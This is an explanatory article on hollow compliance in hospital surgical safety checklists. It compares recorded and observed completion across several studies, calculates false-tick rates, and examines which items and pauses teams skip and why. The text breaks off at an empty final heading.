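# Hollow compliance and checklist fatigue in hospital safety protocols

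## The surgical safety checklist and what a tick claims

Hospital safety protocols are written routines that make staff confirm a few critical facts before they do something hard to undo, such as anaesthetising a patient or making an incision. The best known is the Surgical Safety Checklist, a single page of 19 checks that the World Health Organization (WHO) issued in 2008. Surgical teams work through it aloud at three points in an operation, and somebody marks each item as done, on paper or in the patient's electronic record. Hollow compliance is when somebody records or recites a safety step as done although nobody did the check.

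WHO drew up the checklist with surgeons, anaesthetists, nurses, patient safety experts and patients, as part of the Safe Surgery Saves Lives programme. The programme's targets included unsafe anaesthesia, avoidable infection and poor communication within surgical teams. A pilot study in eight hospitals linked the checklist to fewer deaths and complications, and other hospitals quickly adopted it. According to Lifebox's *Checking In On The Checklist*, by the end of the checklist's first decade, facilities in 70% of countries reported using it, and at least 20 health ministries had made it a national standard.

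### One operation, three pauses

Suppose a man comes in to have a hernia in his right groin repaired. WHO (2009) says in its implementation manual that one person should run the checklist. This coordinator is often the circulating nurse, who moves around the room while colleagues work at the operating table, but any clinician taking part in the operation can do it.

Sign-in takes place before anaesthesia, with at least the nurse and the anaesthetist present. The patient, still awake, confirms his name, the operation, the side and his consent. The coordinator looks for the surgeon's pen mark on his skin, then asks the anaesthetist whether the anaesthesia machine and drugs have been checked and whether the pulse oximeter, which reads the oxygen in the patient's blood, is on him and working. The coordinator also asks whether the patient has an allergy, a difficult airway or a risk of losing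 more than half a litre of blood. WHO prefers the surgeon to be present for sign-in but does not require it.

The time-out comes just before the first incision, and everyone stops for it. People who have not yet met give their names and roles. The coordinator asks whether everyone agrees on the patient's identity, the procedure and the site, for example a hernia repair on the right side, and the surgeon, the anaesthetist and the nurse must each answer. If the patient needs an antibiotic, someone confirms that he received it within the last hour. The surgeon describes any unusual steps, the likely length of the operation and the expected blood loss. The anaesthetist and the nurses raise their own concerns, and the scrub nurse confirms that the instruments are sterile. In a routine case, WHO allows very short answers, such as the anaesthetist's statement that there is no special concern. This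 part of the list is hard for an observer to judge, because a considered "no concerns" sounds the same as a reflexive one.

Sign-out happens before the patient leaves the room. The team confirms which operation it performed, the nurse confirms the counts of sponges, needles and instruments, and somebody reads the specimen labels aloud. The team also notes faulty equipment and discusses the patient's recovery.

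The checklist has two kinds of items. Procedural checks, such as identity, site and allergy, have a right answer, while communication prompts, such as introductions and expected difficulties, exist to make people talk. Møller, Sørensen and colleagues (2025) use this division in *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?*, taking it from earlier work by Singer and colleagues. The division is rough (they class the pulse oximeter as a communication prompt, though it either works or it doesn't), but it affects what a tick in the record means. A tick beside "known allergy" is true or false, whereas one beside "anticipated critical events" means at most that some conversation happened, whether good or poor.

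Local practice varies a good deal, and WHO encourages hospitals to adapt the list. The gynaecological theatre in Copenhagen that Møller and colleagues studied used a 28-item version with 15 items at sign-in, although WHO considers five to nine per pause ideal. The list appeared only on a computer screen. Only the operating room nurses could tick it, but the gynaecologist spoke the items at time-out in 43 of 45 operations.

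*No signs of check-list fatigue* (Timm-Holzer, Tschan and colleagues, 2023) describes different routines again in three Swiss hospitals. In one, the circulating nurse read out eleven mandatory items and whoever had the information answered. In the other two, the surgeon led, mostly in conversation with the anaesthetists. Their lists had six items. Two or three were mandatory, and the rest were discussed if the surgeon or the anaesthetists thought them relevant. None of the three hospitals had a formal sign-out. A "complete" time-out could therefore mean eleven items in one hospital and two in another.

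WHO treated the paper form as secondary. Its manual lets hospitals decide whether to file the sheet in the patient's record, and warns that the list will probably work far less well as a purely written instrument. Health systems have since used the record as a measure of quality. *Quality statement 6* from NICE, which sets standards for care in England, defines quality as the proportion of operations with a completed checklist and suggests electronic patient records as a source for the figure. A manager who uses those records gets a count of ticks. By contrast, *Side errors in neurosurgery and human factors training* describes a "knife check", in which at least two members of staff challenge each other aloud just before the surgeon takes the scalpel. Paper records of this check were deliberately not kept.

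### Five things a tick may mean

A tick beside the surgical site item on the checklist may mean that the pause took place, that somebody addressed the site, that they did so at the right time, that the team was paying attention, or that the exchange could have caught a wrong site. Each of these is a stronger claim than the one before, and each can be true even if the next is not.

All 45 operations in the Copenhagen videos included a time-out, but in 11 of them nobody said the site aloud during it. The electronic record listed the site as verified at time-out in all 45. The ticks were therefore accurate as evidence of a pause, but wrong about a quarter of the time as evidence of a spoken check.

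A team can also discuss the surgical site at the wrong moment. WHO wants the side confirmed with the patient before anaesthesia and then again just before the incision, because in between colleagues may turn the patient, drapes may cover the mark, or a different surgeon may take over. The second confirmation includes the patient's position where it matters. The Copenhagen teams sometimes discussed positioning before anaesthesia, but Møller and colleagues never heard them discuss it at time-out, where the teams' own checklist placed it.

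The checklist also depends on the team's attention. A surgeon may announce "right side" at the right moment while one colleague is opening instruments and another is on the phone. Møller and colleagues counted people as focused only if they had stopped other tasks and conversations. They call the share of people who were focused "engagement", and it averaged 77% at time-out. This measure covers only what a camera can see, so someone counted as focused may not be listening.

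The last claim, that the check could have caught an error, is the hardest to establish, because a team can go through the list and still cut in the wrong place. *CORESS Feedback* (Corbett, 2025), a collection of cases from a confidential reporting system for UK surgeons, describes a four-year-old girl due to have a hernia at her navel repaired. She was upset, and to calm her a trainee surgeon drew the site mark as a smiley face, higher up on her abdomen. Staff checked her in without inspecting the mark, and the team held its time-out before the surgeon scrubbed in. The trainee then made the incision at the smiley face, by then believing the operation was to repair an upper abdominal hernia. The consultant walked in just afterwards, noticed the error and performed the right operation.

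The surgeon who reported the case said the team had used the appropriate checklists. The early time-out may have contributed, but the larger weakness seems to be that nobody compared the mark with the operation on the consent form. A team can agree on the name of an operation without checking the mark on the skin. A mark can also be out of sight when it is needed. In an older case from the same reporting system, a surgeon who had placed the mark high to keep it out of the operating field could not see it and injected local anaesthetic into the wrong side.

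Video can show whether a pause took place, whether and when somebody said an item aloud, and roughly who stopped to listen, but not whether anyone would have noticed a wrong surgical side. To test that, somebody has to introduce a mistake on purpose and see what the team does, as Muensterer, Kreutz and colleagues did during real time-outs (*Timeout procedure in paediatric surgery*, 2021).

### When compliance is hollow, and when it only looks so

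Compliance is clearly hollow when the record has a tick for a pause that nobody held or an item that nobody addressed. It is also hollow when somebody recites the words but nobody, including the speaker, compares them with the patient. A mistimed check can be partly hollow. The Copenhagen teams counted sponges and instruments aloud in every operation, but often too early for the count to fall within sign-out. They did count, but the early counts were a poor guide to what was inside the patient when the wound closed. When an attentive team works through a badly designed check, the fault lies in the design rather than the team's compliance, and it needs a different remedy.

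Intent also matters. Another of Corbett's cases concerns a 56-year-old woman with a suspected skin cancer on her shoulder. Her surgeon had expected a day in clinic, learned on arrival that she would be operating, and was running late. A briefing introduced the week before, after an inspection, delayed the start further. Nobody marked the site, and the surgeon removed the wrong lesion. The checklist recorded the site as "marked" because somebody had filled in the form before the operating list began, to save time. The patient discovered the mistake three days later when the dressing came loose, and the lesion still on her shoulder proved to be cancerous.

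That entry was false at the time, and whoever made it must have known that the site had not yet been marked. It is less clear whether to call it deliberate falsification, because the person may have fully expected the surgeon to mark the site later. False entries of that kind are probably much more common than ones meant to conceal an omission, though nobody can distinguish the two from the tick alone.

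Staff can tick an item falsely out of habit, without meaning to deceive anyone. In a case that Corbett reprints from a 2014 NHS England report, a patient's heart stopped on the ward four days after valve surgery. The leads for the pacemaker and defibrillator were missing from the resuscitation trolley, which delayed the rescue considerably. Staff checked the trolley every morning and had ticked the leads as present, and nobody had removed them since. They found the list long and unnecessary because usually nothing was wrong. Someone who has found the leads in place every previous morning can easily see them there again. In *The checklist checkup & checklist fatigue*, Datt (2024), a perfusionist (the specialist who runs the heart-lung machine), admits to sometimes not paying proper attention to a checklist, especially when there is time to do it properly.

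These are single reports from people who chose to come forward. They establish that such things happen and give no idea how often.

The third possibility is that staff did a task without saying so aloud. In Copenhagen the anaesthesia staff did check the machine and the pulse oximeter, but they confirmed each aloud in only one of the 45 operations. Møller and colleagues counted an item as completed only if somebody said it, so they scored nearly all of these checks as not done. The tick in the record was therefore more accurate than the video score about whether the equipment had been checked. A silent check gives nobody else the chance to object, but the patient is still much better off than if nobody had looked at the oximeter. Observed completion, the share of items that an observer or a recording shows were carried out, always depends on what counts as carrying out an item.

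Records can also understate the work done. *The introduction of a safety checklist in two UK hospital emergency departments* describes nurses who took patients' observations and wrote them on the usual chart, but left the checklist blank when the department was busy. The nurses regarded the second entry as duplication.

### Work as imagined and work as done

Safety researchers describe this as a difference between work as imagined, which is what people assume, openly or not, about how a job should go, and work as done, which is how it actually goes. In *Can We Ever Imagine How Work Is Done?*, Hollnagel (2017) traces the distinction to French ergonomics of the 1950s. He argues that nobody can prescribe work precisely, because a procedure assumes conditions (enough time, the expected staff, working equipment) that its writers also imagined, usually from somewhere else and with out-of-date information.

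For Hollnagel, then, a gap between the two is not automatically an error by the people doing the work. In PSNet's *In Conversation With… Erik Hollnagel, PhD* (2019), he gives the example of nurses who were told to take computer trolleys everywhere but could not bring them into the rooms of patients in sterile conditions, so they had to find a way round the rule. Sign-in in Copenhagen may be a milder case. Teams rarely went through the items in order, and spread them across the patient's arrival and the preparations for anaesthesia. WHO's manual expressly allows the coordinator to take the items one at a time as the preparations proceed, although the result looks disorderly on video.

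Hollnagel's distinction is a reason to find out what staff were doing when a check was missed before deciding that they were careless. But the argument has limits, because no local condition makes it sensible to record a site as marked when it isn't.

Three explanations for hollow compliance recur in the literature, and all three still need testing. Checklist fatigue is the supposed loss of attention and care as the number of required checklists grows; Timm-Holzer and colleagues note that researchers have rarely examined how one such intervention affects another. The surgeon who reported the missing leads used the same phrase for the dulling effect of repeating one list every day, which needs separate evidence. Alarm fatigue is a slower or missing response to alarms after many have required no action, although the scoping review *Alarm fatigue in healthcare* found that much of the literature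 does not fully define the term. Defensive documentation is record-keeping done mainly to protect staff or the institution from blame, a failed audit or a lawsuit. AORN's article *Medical Malpractice* explains the reasoning to operating room staff: "In court, the medical record is the care rendered."

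## The gap between recorded and observed completion

Researchers check safety records by watching or recording operations and comparing what they see with the completed checklists. They have repeatedly found that the records overstate what teams do. Their estimates of the overstatement range from 24 percentage points to more than 96, and much of that spread probably comes from how they counted.

The Copenhagen videos allow the most detailed comparison, because Møller and colleagues published the recorded and observed counts for every item. On average, the electronic record showed 89% of the checklist's items as done, while the researchers heard 47%. The recorded rate was higher in all three pauses: 80% against 40% at sign-in, 95% against 47% at time-out, and 92% against 57% at sign-out. Nurses also recorded a sign-out in 42 of the 45 operations, although the video showed one in only 36.

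### Gap and false-tick rate

Two numbers describe how far a record departs from events:

- gap = recorded completion − observed completion
- false-tick rate = ticked items that nobody observed ÷ all ticked items

The gap is easier to calculate because it needs only two averages, but items that were ticked and not done cancel out items that were done and not ticked. The false-tick rate is closer to what a reader of the record wants to know, which is how often a ticked item was not done. To calculate it, a researcher has to match each tick to an observation of the same item in the same operation.

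One sign-in item covers the risk of losing more than half a litre of blood. Nurses ticked it in 31 of the 45 operations, and the researchers heard somebody mention it in two, a gap of 29 operations, or 64 percentage points. The two sources agreed in 16 operations (36%) and disagreed in 29. Since ticks outnumber mentions by exactly 29, every disagreement must have been a tick without a spoken mention. Both operations with a spoken mention also had a tick, and 14 operations had neither. The false-tick rate is 29 out of 31, or 94%.

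The record can also understate completion. In all 45 operations, somebody confirmed the patient's identity aloud at sign-in, but nurses ticked that item in only 39. The false-tick rate for that item is zero, and the gap is negative.

The checklist item on the risk of aspiration, in which stomach contents enter the lungs under anaesthesia, shows that a small gap can hide many false ticks. Nurses ticked the item in 31 operations and the researchers heard it discussed in 30, a gap of two percentage points. Yet the two sources agreed in only 26 operations. By the same arithmetic as before, ten operations had a tick and no discussion, and nine had a discussion and no tick. Nearly a third of the ticks were therefore false.

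The table repeats this calculation for several of the Copenhagen items. The counts come from Møller and colleagues, and the last two columns are calculated from those counts and the agreement rates they published.

| Item | Ticked (of 45) | Heard (of 45) | Gap, percentage points | False-tick rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient identity, sign-in | 39 | 45 | −13 | 0% |
| Risk of aspiration, sign-in | 31 | 30 | 2 | 32% |
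| Known allergies, sign-in | 40 | 37 | 7 | 15% |
| Surgical site, time-out | 45 | 34 | 24 | 24% |
| Procedure, sign-in | 45 | 27 | 40 | 40% |
| Risk of blood loss, sign-in | 31 | 2 | 64 | 94% |
| Anaesthetist's concerns, time-out | 40 | 10 | 67 | 78% |
| Team introductions, time-out | 43 | 3 | 89 | 93% |

Across the whole time-out, nurses ticked 342 items, and for 177 of those (52%) the researchers heard nothing at the right moment.

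Møller and colleagues noticed that the sign-in records fell into two groups, 31 that were nearly full and 14 that were much emptier. Nurses ticked five items in all of the 31 and in none of the 14: aspiration, blood loss, antibiotics, the display of scans, and the check of the anaesthesia machine and drugs. Most of these are the anaesthesia team's responsibility. The nurse at the computer most likely either ticked all five together or left them all blank.

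If so, a tick is weak evidence that the team completed the particular item beside it. The aspiration figures support this. The team discussed the risk in 21 of the 31 operations with a tick (68%) and in nine of the 14 without one (64%). The numbers are small, but for this item the tick gave almost no indication of whether the discussion had taken place.

### Comparisons in other hospitals

The nearest parallel comes from a hybrid operating room, a theatre with built-in imaging where surgeons treat blood vessels from the inside. *Reported Versus Observed Surgical Safety Checklist Time-Out Adherence in the Hybrid OR* (Rennie, Soenens and colleagues, 2026) compared the surgical team's own record of the time-out with video of 212 procedures at one centre between May 2021 and December 2022. The teams reported doing 95.5% of the items, a median of 15 per procedure, but the video showed 46.8%, a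 median of seven. Observed completion was significantly lower than reported completion for nearly every item, though not for the patient's name.

These averages are enough to set a minimum for the false-tick rate. Even if every item seen on the video also had a tick, 48.7 of every 95.5 ticks would have no matching item on the video, so at least 51% of ticks were false by the video's standard. That is close to the 52% for the Copenhagen time-outs, but the lists and the scoring differed, so the two figures are only loosely comparable.

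Hybrid-room teams did not start a time-out in about one in eight procedures. If the average counts those procedures as zero, teams that did start one covered about 53% of the items. More experienced surgeons were less likely to start the time-out or to complete it thoroughly.

The largest discrepancy comes from a hospital in Adelaide, where an audit of patients' notes put compliance with the checklist at 100%, while observers in the operating rooms put it at 3.5% (Brown, Bermingham and colleagues, 2021, *Surgical safety checklist audits may be misleading!*). This was the baseline for a project to improve how staff used the list. The 3.5% is most likely the share of checklists with no missing elements, not the share of items completed, since even hurried teams usually confirm the patient's name.

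Salgado, Barber and Danic (2019), in *Objective Assessment of Checklist Fidelity Using Digital Audio Recording*, found the smallest gap. They made audio-only recordings at a hospital in the United States and scored them with their own system. Teams had "precisely executed" the checklist 73.6% of the time, compared with a previously reported rate of 97.6%. Because the reported rate is older than the recordings, some of the 24-point difference could reflect a change in practice or in the definition of compliance. The study gives no false-tick rate, because nobody matched ticks to recordings.

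Some of Salgado's figures for individual items, reported in Patient Safety Solutions' *Another Way to Verify Checklist Compliance* (2017), are much worse than the overall figure. Teams confirmed the procedure against the consent form in 69% of cases. In 43%, they asked at the end whether the sponge, needle and instrument counts were complete, and in 22% they asked about equipment problems. They had quiet for the final part of the checklist in only 20%.

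In *Implementing a surgical checklist*, a study at a children's hospital, Levy, Senter and Hawkins (2012) reported poor adherence to individual items and blamed the way the hospital had introduced the list. A blog post about the study, *Paper* (2012), gives the figure as four of 13 items in most cases. This figure is second-hand, but it fits with a later study by several of the same researchers. In *Multifaceted interventions improve adherence to the surgical checklist* (Rogers, Kao and colleagues, 2014), observers watched 144 operations as a baseline. Teams completed 30% of the checkpoints, and no operation had all of them. These figures are evidence of low completion, but they cover only observed completion and so don't measure the gap.

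Other work suggests a similar gap, though with less precise numbers. In *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado*, Biffl, Gallagher and colleagues (2015) observed operations because the state's hospitals described checklist use as standard practice, while a statewide survey suggested it was inconsistent. Ten hospitals submitted 854 observations. In Britain, *Compliance and use of the World Health Organization checklist* (2013) contrasts high rates in hospital audits with weaker performance under direct observation.

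Gagliardi, Straus and colleagues (2014), in *Multiple Interacting Factors Influence Adherence, and Outcomes Associated with Surgical Safety Checklists*, interviewed 29 nurses, 13 surgeons and nine anaesthetists, and concluded that hospitals often recorded the checklist as complete when it was not. Interviews cannot show how often this happens, but because staff themselves describe the problem, it is hard to attribute the whole gap to researchers applying an unreasonable standard.

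### Whole lists and single items

A "compliance" percentage may mean the share of operations that had a time-out, the share of checklist items completed, or the share of operations in which the team completed every item. The 45 Copenhagen time-outs score 100% by the first measure and 47% by the second. They score zero by the third because nobody mentioned the patient's position or the sterile field during any of them.

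Whole-list scoring counts a checklist as complete only if every item is done, so the rate can be low even when teams do most of the items. If a team does each of WHO's 19 items with a probability of 90%, independently of the others, its chance of completing the whole list is 0.9^19, or about 14%. Under the same assumption, a whole-list rate of 3.5% could come from teams that did 84% of the items. Real omissions tend to cluster, so the relation is looser in practice. Singer, Molina and Li (2016) had trained observers rate both completion and teamwork, and found the checklist used as intended in only 3% of cases, which doesn't mean that surgical teams ignored 97% of the items.

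The two scores can also both be low, as they were in the children's hospital Rogers and colleagues studied. So a whole-list figure alone does not show whether a team omits one prompt or most of them, and Brown's 3.5% cannot be compared directly with Møller's 47%.

Measured completion also depends on how strictly observers judge each item. Periop Leader, a trade publication, summarises a study of 591 operations that scored the checks before incision by two criteria. Teams adhered to about 96% of items but completed only 77% to 81% of them "purposefully". For the same staff and operations, the stricter criterion lowered the score by at least 15 percentage points.

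### Does the spoken-word rule create the gap?

Møller and colleagues counted an item only if somebody said it during the right pause, so they scored silent checks of the anaesthesia machine and pulse oximeter as missing, along with early sponge counts. They also acknowledge that some sign-in items took place before the patient reached the operating room, so the camera could not record them.

The published counts can be used to estimate the effect of this criterion. Giving teams credit for both equipment checks in every operation raises sign-in completion from 40% to 53%, against the 80% recorded. Counting the early sponge and instrument counts as done in the 36 operations with a sign-out raises sign-out completion from 57% to 68%, against 92% recorded. Assuming, very generously, that every team silently checked the patient's position and the sterile field raises time-out completion from 47%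 to 72%, against 95% recorded. The criterion therefore accounts for about half of the gap at time-out and about a third at sign-in and sign-out, leaving a gap of 23 to 27 points in each pause.

Most of what remains at time-out is introductions and the anaesthetist's concerns, which must be spoken aloud to serve their purpose. A nurse may reasonably have ticked introductions because everyone in the room already knew each other, but a reader of the record couldn't tell that tick from one made when introductions were skipped without good reason. The same ambiguity affects items that don't apply to a particular patient. Patient Safety Solutions wondered whether Salgado's low figure for labelling specimens (34%) included operations in which the surgeon took no specimen.

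The Copenhagen rule was lenient in other respects. A check counted as done if one person spoke, whether or not anyone replied. For the risks of airway trouble and aspiration, the researchers accepted any relevant remark, such as a question about loose teeth or heartburn. A stricter rule that needed an answer from the surgeon, the anaesthetist and the nurse, as WHO requires for the surgical site, could only have lowered the observed completion rate.

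Engagement was imperfect at time-out, lower at sign-out (66%) and higher at sign-in (86%). The sign-in figure overstates engagement because people came and went so much that the researchers measured it only when somebody confirmed the patient's identity. Teams with higher engagement completed significantly more items only at sign-out. Rennie's group scored the quality of the time-out with an observation tool called CheckPOINT, and engagement scored lower than adherence, communication and attitude.

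### Observers, samples and sellers

People tend to follow rules better when they know someone is watching, which researchers call the Hawthorne effect. This should make the gap look smaller than it is, because it raises observed completion while recorded completion is already near its ceiling. If an observer's presence raised completion among the teams in Adelaide, their usual rate was below 3.5%. In Copenhagen the recorder had been in the theatre for nearly a year, so staff may have stopped noticing it.

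Selection could bias the results in the same direction. The Copenhagen system ran only from 7 a.m. to 5 p.m. and stayed off when anyone refused consent. All but one of the operations were elective. Emergencies at night, when a team has the least time for a checklist, hardly appear in the data.

Most of the direct comparisons come from one hospital each, and Møller's from a single room. Hospitals where someone already suspects a problem are also more likely to be studied, so these gaps may be larger than average. Larger video studies suggest that teams commonly leave items unspoken, but do not establish how often. Surgical Safety Technologies' *The OR Black Box* summarises 3,879 elective operations at one referral centre, where teams completed 67% of items overall and 61% at time-out, clearly better than in Copenhagen. *Remote Assessment of Real-World Surgical Safety Checklist Performance*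 (2024), which covers several institutions, also found that teams did not routinely discuss many items at time-out and in the debriefing after surgery. Neither source gives the recorded completion rate for comparison.

Evidence that paper and electronic records are unreliable is also good publicity for the company that sells the OR Black Box, the system used in both the Copenhagen study and Rennie's. It records video and sound in the operating room alongside data from the equipment. Teodor Grantcharov, one of Møller's co-authors, developed it, according to the American College of Surgeons. The raters watched the Copenhagen videos in Toronto at Surgical Safety Technologies, which sells the system. On its sales page, *Maximize compliance with your surgical safety checklist*, the company offers hospitals a module that monitors checklists and promises to "reduce bias of observation".

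The raters had some discretion. Three members of the research group scored five operations independently and settled their differences by discussion. Pairs then scored 30 more together, and one member scored the last ten alone. A rater who expected omissions could have missed a few mumbled items, but it is much harder to see how that could turn, say, 40 introductions into three.

The better reason not to dismiss the finding is that researchers who didn't use the OR Black Box also found a gap. Brown's observers watched in person, and Salgado's group used its own audio recorder. The exact size of the gap in the two OR Black Box studies deserves some caution, but the evidence that a gap exists doesn't depend on them.

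### What a missing word says about missing care

A false tick makes the record wrong about the check, but whether the patient also missed out on care depends on the item. In Copenhagen, nurses ticked the sign-in question about antibiotics in 31 operations, and the researchers heard it in five. The patients who needed an antibiotic may still have received one, because an anaesthetist can give the drug without announcing it. Møller and colleagues leave this to future studies, which would have to compare the videos with drug records and later infections.

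A sponge count's usefulness depends partly on its timing. The Copenhagen teams mentioned the counts in only 42% of their sign-outs. Their patients did receive a count, but it was earlier and less useful than the ticked box implied.

When a checklist item prompts staff to communicate, the conversation is the care it calls for. If the anaesthetist is worried about the patient's heart but doesn't say so, the surgeon lacks that information, however carefully the anaesthetist has prepared. If she has no worry, her silence does little harm. Viewers cannot tell these cases apart on the video, so the 31 times anaesthetic concerns were ticked without anything being said were missed chances to share a worry, and an unknown number of them mattered.

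The Copenhagen data also cover far too few patients to connect missing items with harm. Eight of the 45 patients returned to hospital within 30 days. Their teams had completed 43% of items at sign-in and 45% at time-out, both close to the overall averages. At sign-out they had completed 49%, somewhat below the average for that stage.

The gap is more certain to harm research that uses ticks to measure whether a check took place. Brown and colleagues warn that it may undermine other retrospective studies that depend on data entered by staff. For example, a researcher with only the Copenhagen records could not compare patients whose teams confirmed the site at time-out with patients whose teams did not, because the records would show no patients in the second group.

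## Which items are skipped or rushed, and why

Surgical teams nearly always confirm the patient's name and the operation, but they often leave out questions about scans, blood loss and the anaesthetist's concerns. Many teams also skip the entire sign-out. Some of these omissions are sensible and some are dangerous, but they all count the same in a completion rate.

### The missing sign-out

*Compliance and quality in administration of a surgical safety checklist* (Vogts, Hannam and colleagues, 2011) covers 100 operations at Auckland City Hospital in New Zealand, one of the sites of WHO's pilot study. The observer was a medical student, whose presence in the theatre needed no explanation. Teams held a sign-in in 99 operations, a time-out in 94 and a sign-out in two.

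Other observational studies have also found that teams often skip sign-out. *Compliance and use of the World Health Organization checklist* covers 294 operations observed in five UK hospitals, where teams attempted a time-out in 87.4% and a sign-out in 8.8%. In *A prospective, observational study of the effects of implementation strategy on compliance*, Hannam, Glass and colleagues (2013) compared a hospital from the WHO pilot with a neighbouring hospital that had introduced the checklist on its own, and found that sign-out was the least common pause in both. The main exception is a Geneva study, *Is the Surgical Safety Checklist successfully conducted?* (2013), which reports rates of 99% for both time-out and sign-out.

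| Source | Sign-in held | Time-out held | Sign-out held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vogts and colleagues, Auckland | 99% | 94% | 2% |
| Hannam and colleagues, pilot hospital | 96% | 99% | 22% |
| Hannam and colleagues, neighbouring hospital | 31% | 48% | 9% |
| *Compliance and use of the World Health Organization checklist*, UK | not recorded | 87% | 9% |
| *Is the Surgical Safety Checklist successfully conducted?*, Geneva | not studied | 99% | 99% |
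| Møller and colleagues, Copenhagen | 100% | 100% | 80% |

The Geneva sign-outs were less thorough than that figure suggests. The observers there wanted one team member to confirm each item and another to validate it. Confirmation rates for individual items ranged from 72% to 100% in time-outs, but from only 19% to 86% in sign-outs. Teams validated every item in 13% of time-outs and 3% of sign-outs. Still, teams can clearly do sign-outs routinely. Moura (2025), in Periop Leader, summarises a study of 250 operations in which sign-out had the highest adherence of the three pauses, at 88%.

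Hospitals vary widely in how they carry out time-outs. In the five UK hospitals, teams attempted a time-out in 42% to 100% of operations, depending on the hospital, and communicated all the information in 15% to 83% of time-outs. Surgical specialty did not significantly affect whether teams attempted a time-out, which suggests that local habits and management matter more than the kind of surgery.

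Biffl and colleagues found significant differences between specialties in Colorado, which seems to contradict this, but they looked at individual items. General surgeons were less likely than orthopaedic surgeons and neurosurgeons to discuss critical steps, blood loss or the length of the case, while orthopaedic surgeons were less likely to stop what they were doing. The items that nurses usually lead, such as the patient's identity and the sterility of the instruments, did not vary by specialty. Both results could easily be true, because the hospital may determine whether a pause happens and the surgeon may determine which questions get answered.

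### The questions teams leave out

In Auckland, whoever ran the sign-in stated the patient's identity every time, the procedure in 99% of cases, the consent in 96% and any allergies in 95%. But they asked the anaesthetist about a difficult airway, and got an answer, in only 26%, and about the anaesthesia machine in 20%. At time-out, teams agreed on the identity and the procedure every time and on the site in 96% of cases. They confirmed in 16% of cases that the right scans were on display, and the nurses stated or ruled out their own concerns in 3%.

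The Colorado figures are similar. Teams verified the patient and the procedure in 95% to 99% of cases, and the site in 91% of those where it was relevant. They introduced themselves in 30% of cases, and raised the anaesthetist's concerns in 39%, the expected blood loss in 19% and the expected length of the operation in 16%. *Changes in safety climate and teamwork in the operating room* also reports that observers found blood loss, duration and critical steps were omitted most often at time-out.

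The division between procedural checks and communication prompts only partly explains which items are skipped. Teams often skip the procedural check that scans are on display, yet surgeons in Auckland answered the communication prompt about expected problems, by stating them or ruling them out, in 90% of time-outs. A better guide may be whether the person running the checklist can complete the item alone. A nurse with the patient's notes can read out the name, operation, consent and allergies without help, but she needs an anaesthetist to stop and answer the question about a difficult airway.

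Other staff's responses to the nurses in Auckland support this. When the checklist prompted a statement about allergies, the anaesthesia team acknowledged it in 23% of cases. The surgical team was present for 17% of these statements and acknowledged none. Nurses may also skip the item about their own concerns because a nurse usually runs the checklist and would be asking herself or a colleague beside her.

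Teams do not reliably prioritise the most important items. For *Compliance with the WHO Surgical Safety Checklist*, Rydenfält, Johansson and colleagues (2013) filmed 24 operations at a Swedish county hospital. Compliance was highest for identity, procedure and antibiotics. It was among the lowest for scans, the theatre nurses' review and the site of the incision, although checking the site is one of the most direct ways to prevent a wrong operation.

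### Five seconds an item

The median time-out in Copenhagen lasted 0.7 minutes, or about 42 seconds, and the list had eight items:

42 seconds ÷ 8 items ≈ 5 seconds per item

The shortest time-out lasted about 12 seconds, or 1.5 seconds per item. That is enough time to say a patient's name and operation, but not for six people to introduce themselves or for an anaesthetist to explain a concern about the patient's heart.

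The average time per item is only a rough guide because it includes items that nobody mentioned. Copenhagen teams mentioned 47% of the time-out items on average, or just under four of the eight. Dividing the median time of 42 seconds by four gives about 11 seconds per item mentioned. This estimate is also rough, because it combines a median time with a mean number of items and doesn't distinguish one-word answers from real discussions. The teams seem to have saved time mainly by skipping items, and they may have spent a reasonable amount of time on the rest.

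Teams can also work quickly and still cover nearly every item. Schwendimann, Blatter and colleagues (2019), in *Adherence to the WHO surgical safety checklist*, observed 72 time-outs at the University Hospital of Basel. Teams covered nearly all of the 21 items in 96% to 100% of the time-outs. One staff member said the time-out took two to three minutes, which would be about six to nine seconds per item. Staff openly acknowledged the observers in about a fifth of the observations, so being watched may have made teams more thorough.

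Attitudes may affect how long teams take. *The surgical time-out* (Zagarese, Hernandez and colleagues, 2025) analyses 58 observed open-heart operations at two American hospitals, after which staff rated how useful the time-out had been. Time-outs lasted 14 to 127 seconds, with a mean of 61. Teams that rated the time-out as more useful spent longer on it, with a correlation of 0.62. This fell to 0.35 after the researchers adjusted for the surgeon and the hospital, so differences between surgeons and hospitals explained part of the relationship.

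The same study suggests that a longer time-out is not necessarily a better one. The researchers counted how often the circulating nurse had to leave the room to fetch an instrument, which a proper discussion of equipment might have prevented. The adjusted length of the time-out had almost no correlation with these trips (−0.07). Nurses left less often in teams that thought the time-out useful, but the direction of cause is unclear. Staff gave their ratings after the operation, so a smooth operation may have made the time-out seem more useful.

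### No good moment at the end

Sign-in and time-out each come just before a step that cannot go ahead without the team, but sign-out does not. Vogts and colleagues point out that Auckland's rule was to hold sign-out before the surgeons left the room, which did not tie it to a particular event in the patient's care. The nurse who normally ran the checklist was also busy then with the final instrument count and other duties.

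Changing the timing of the sign-out does not easily solve this. Russ and colleagues, cited by Schwendimann and colleagues, found that when teams waited until the wound was closed, the operating surgeon had often left, but when they did it earlier, the nurses had often not finished their counts.

In Basel, teams correctly started and carried out only seven of 32 sign-outs. The observers attributed the failures to the surgeon or nurses having already left, or to the anaesthetist looking after a patient who was waking up. Caring for a patient is a good reason to neglect the checklist, but the effect on the sign-out is the same as when someone has left.

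Workflow probably doesn't fully explain why sign-outs are skipped, because Geneva's teams also had to finish their operations and wake their patients. Vogts and colleagues thought staff in the Auckland theatres had come to accept skipping the sign-out as standard. Once nobody expects a sign-out, a nurse who calls for one has to interrupt colleagues who are already leaving.

### People who are elsewhere

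Team members are also missing from some of the earlier pauses. Sendlhofer, Lumenta and colleagues (2018), in *Reality check of using the surgical safety checklist*, audited 136 operations at the University Hospital of Graz in Austria and found 79 errors in the use of the checklist. The most common, with 22 instances, was holding the time-out before the whole team was in the room. In another 14 cases, the team held the sign-out during or after skin closure, later than the hospital wanted. Only two of the errors were skipped sign-outs.

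In the UK hospitals, the whole team was present for 77% of the attempted time-outs. Surgeons are absent from sign-in far more often. They attended 17% of sign-ins in Auckland, where staff accepted their absence, and gynaecologists took part in two of 45 in Copenhagen. If a question needs the surgeon, the team has to postpone it or proceed without the surgeon's input. Biffl and colleagues suggest that some Colorado teams were saving items until the surgeon arrived.

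Staff can also be present for a check without taking part in it. All three professional groups were in the room at every Auckland time-out, but in nearly half of the time-outs, at least one group had no member who stopped work to take part. This was usually the surgeons or the anaesthetists. The whole team stopped in only 15% of time-outs.

### Questions that seem to have been answered

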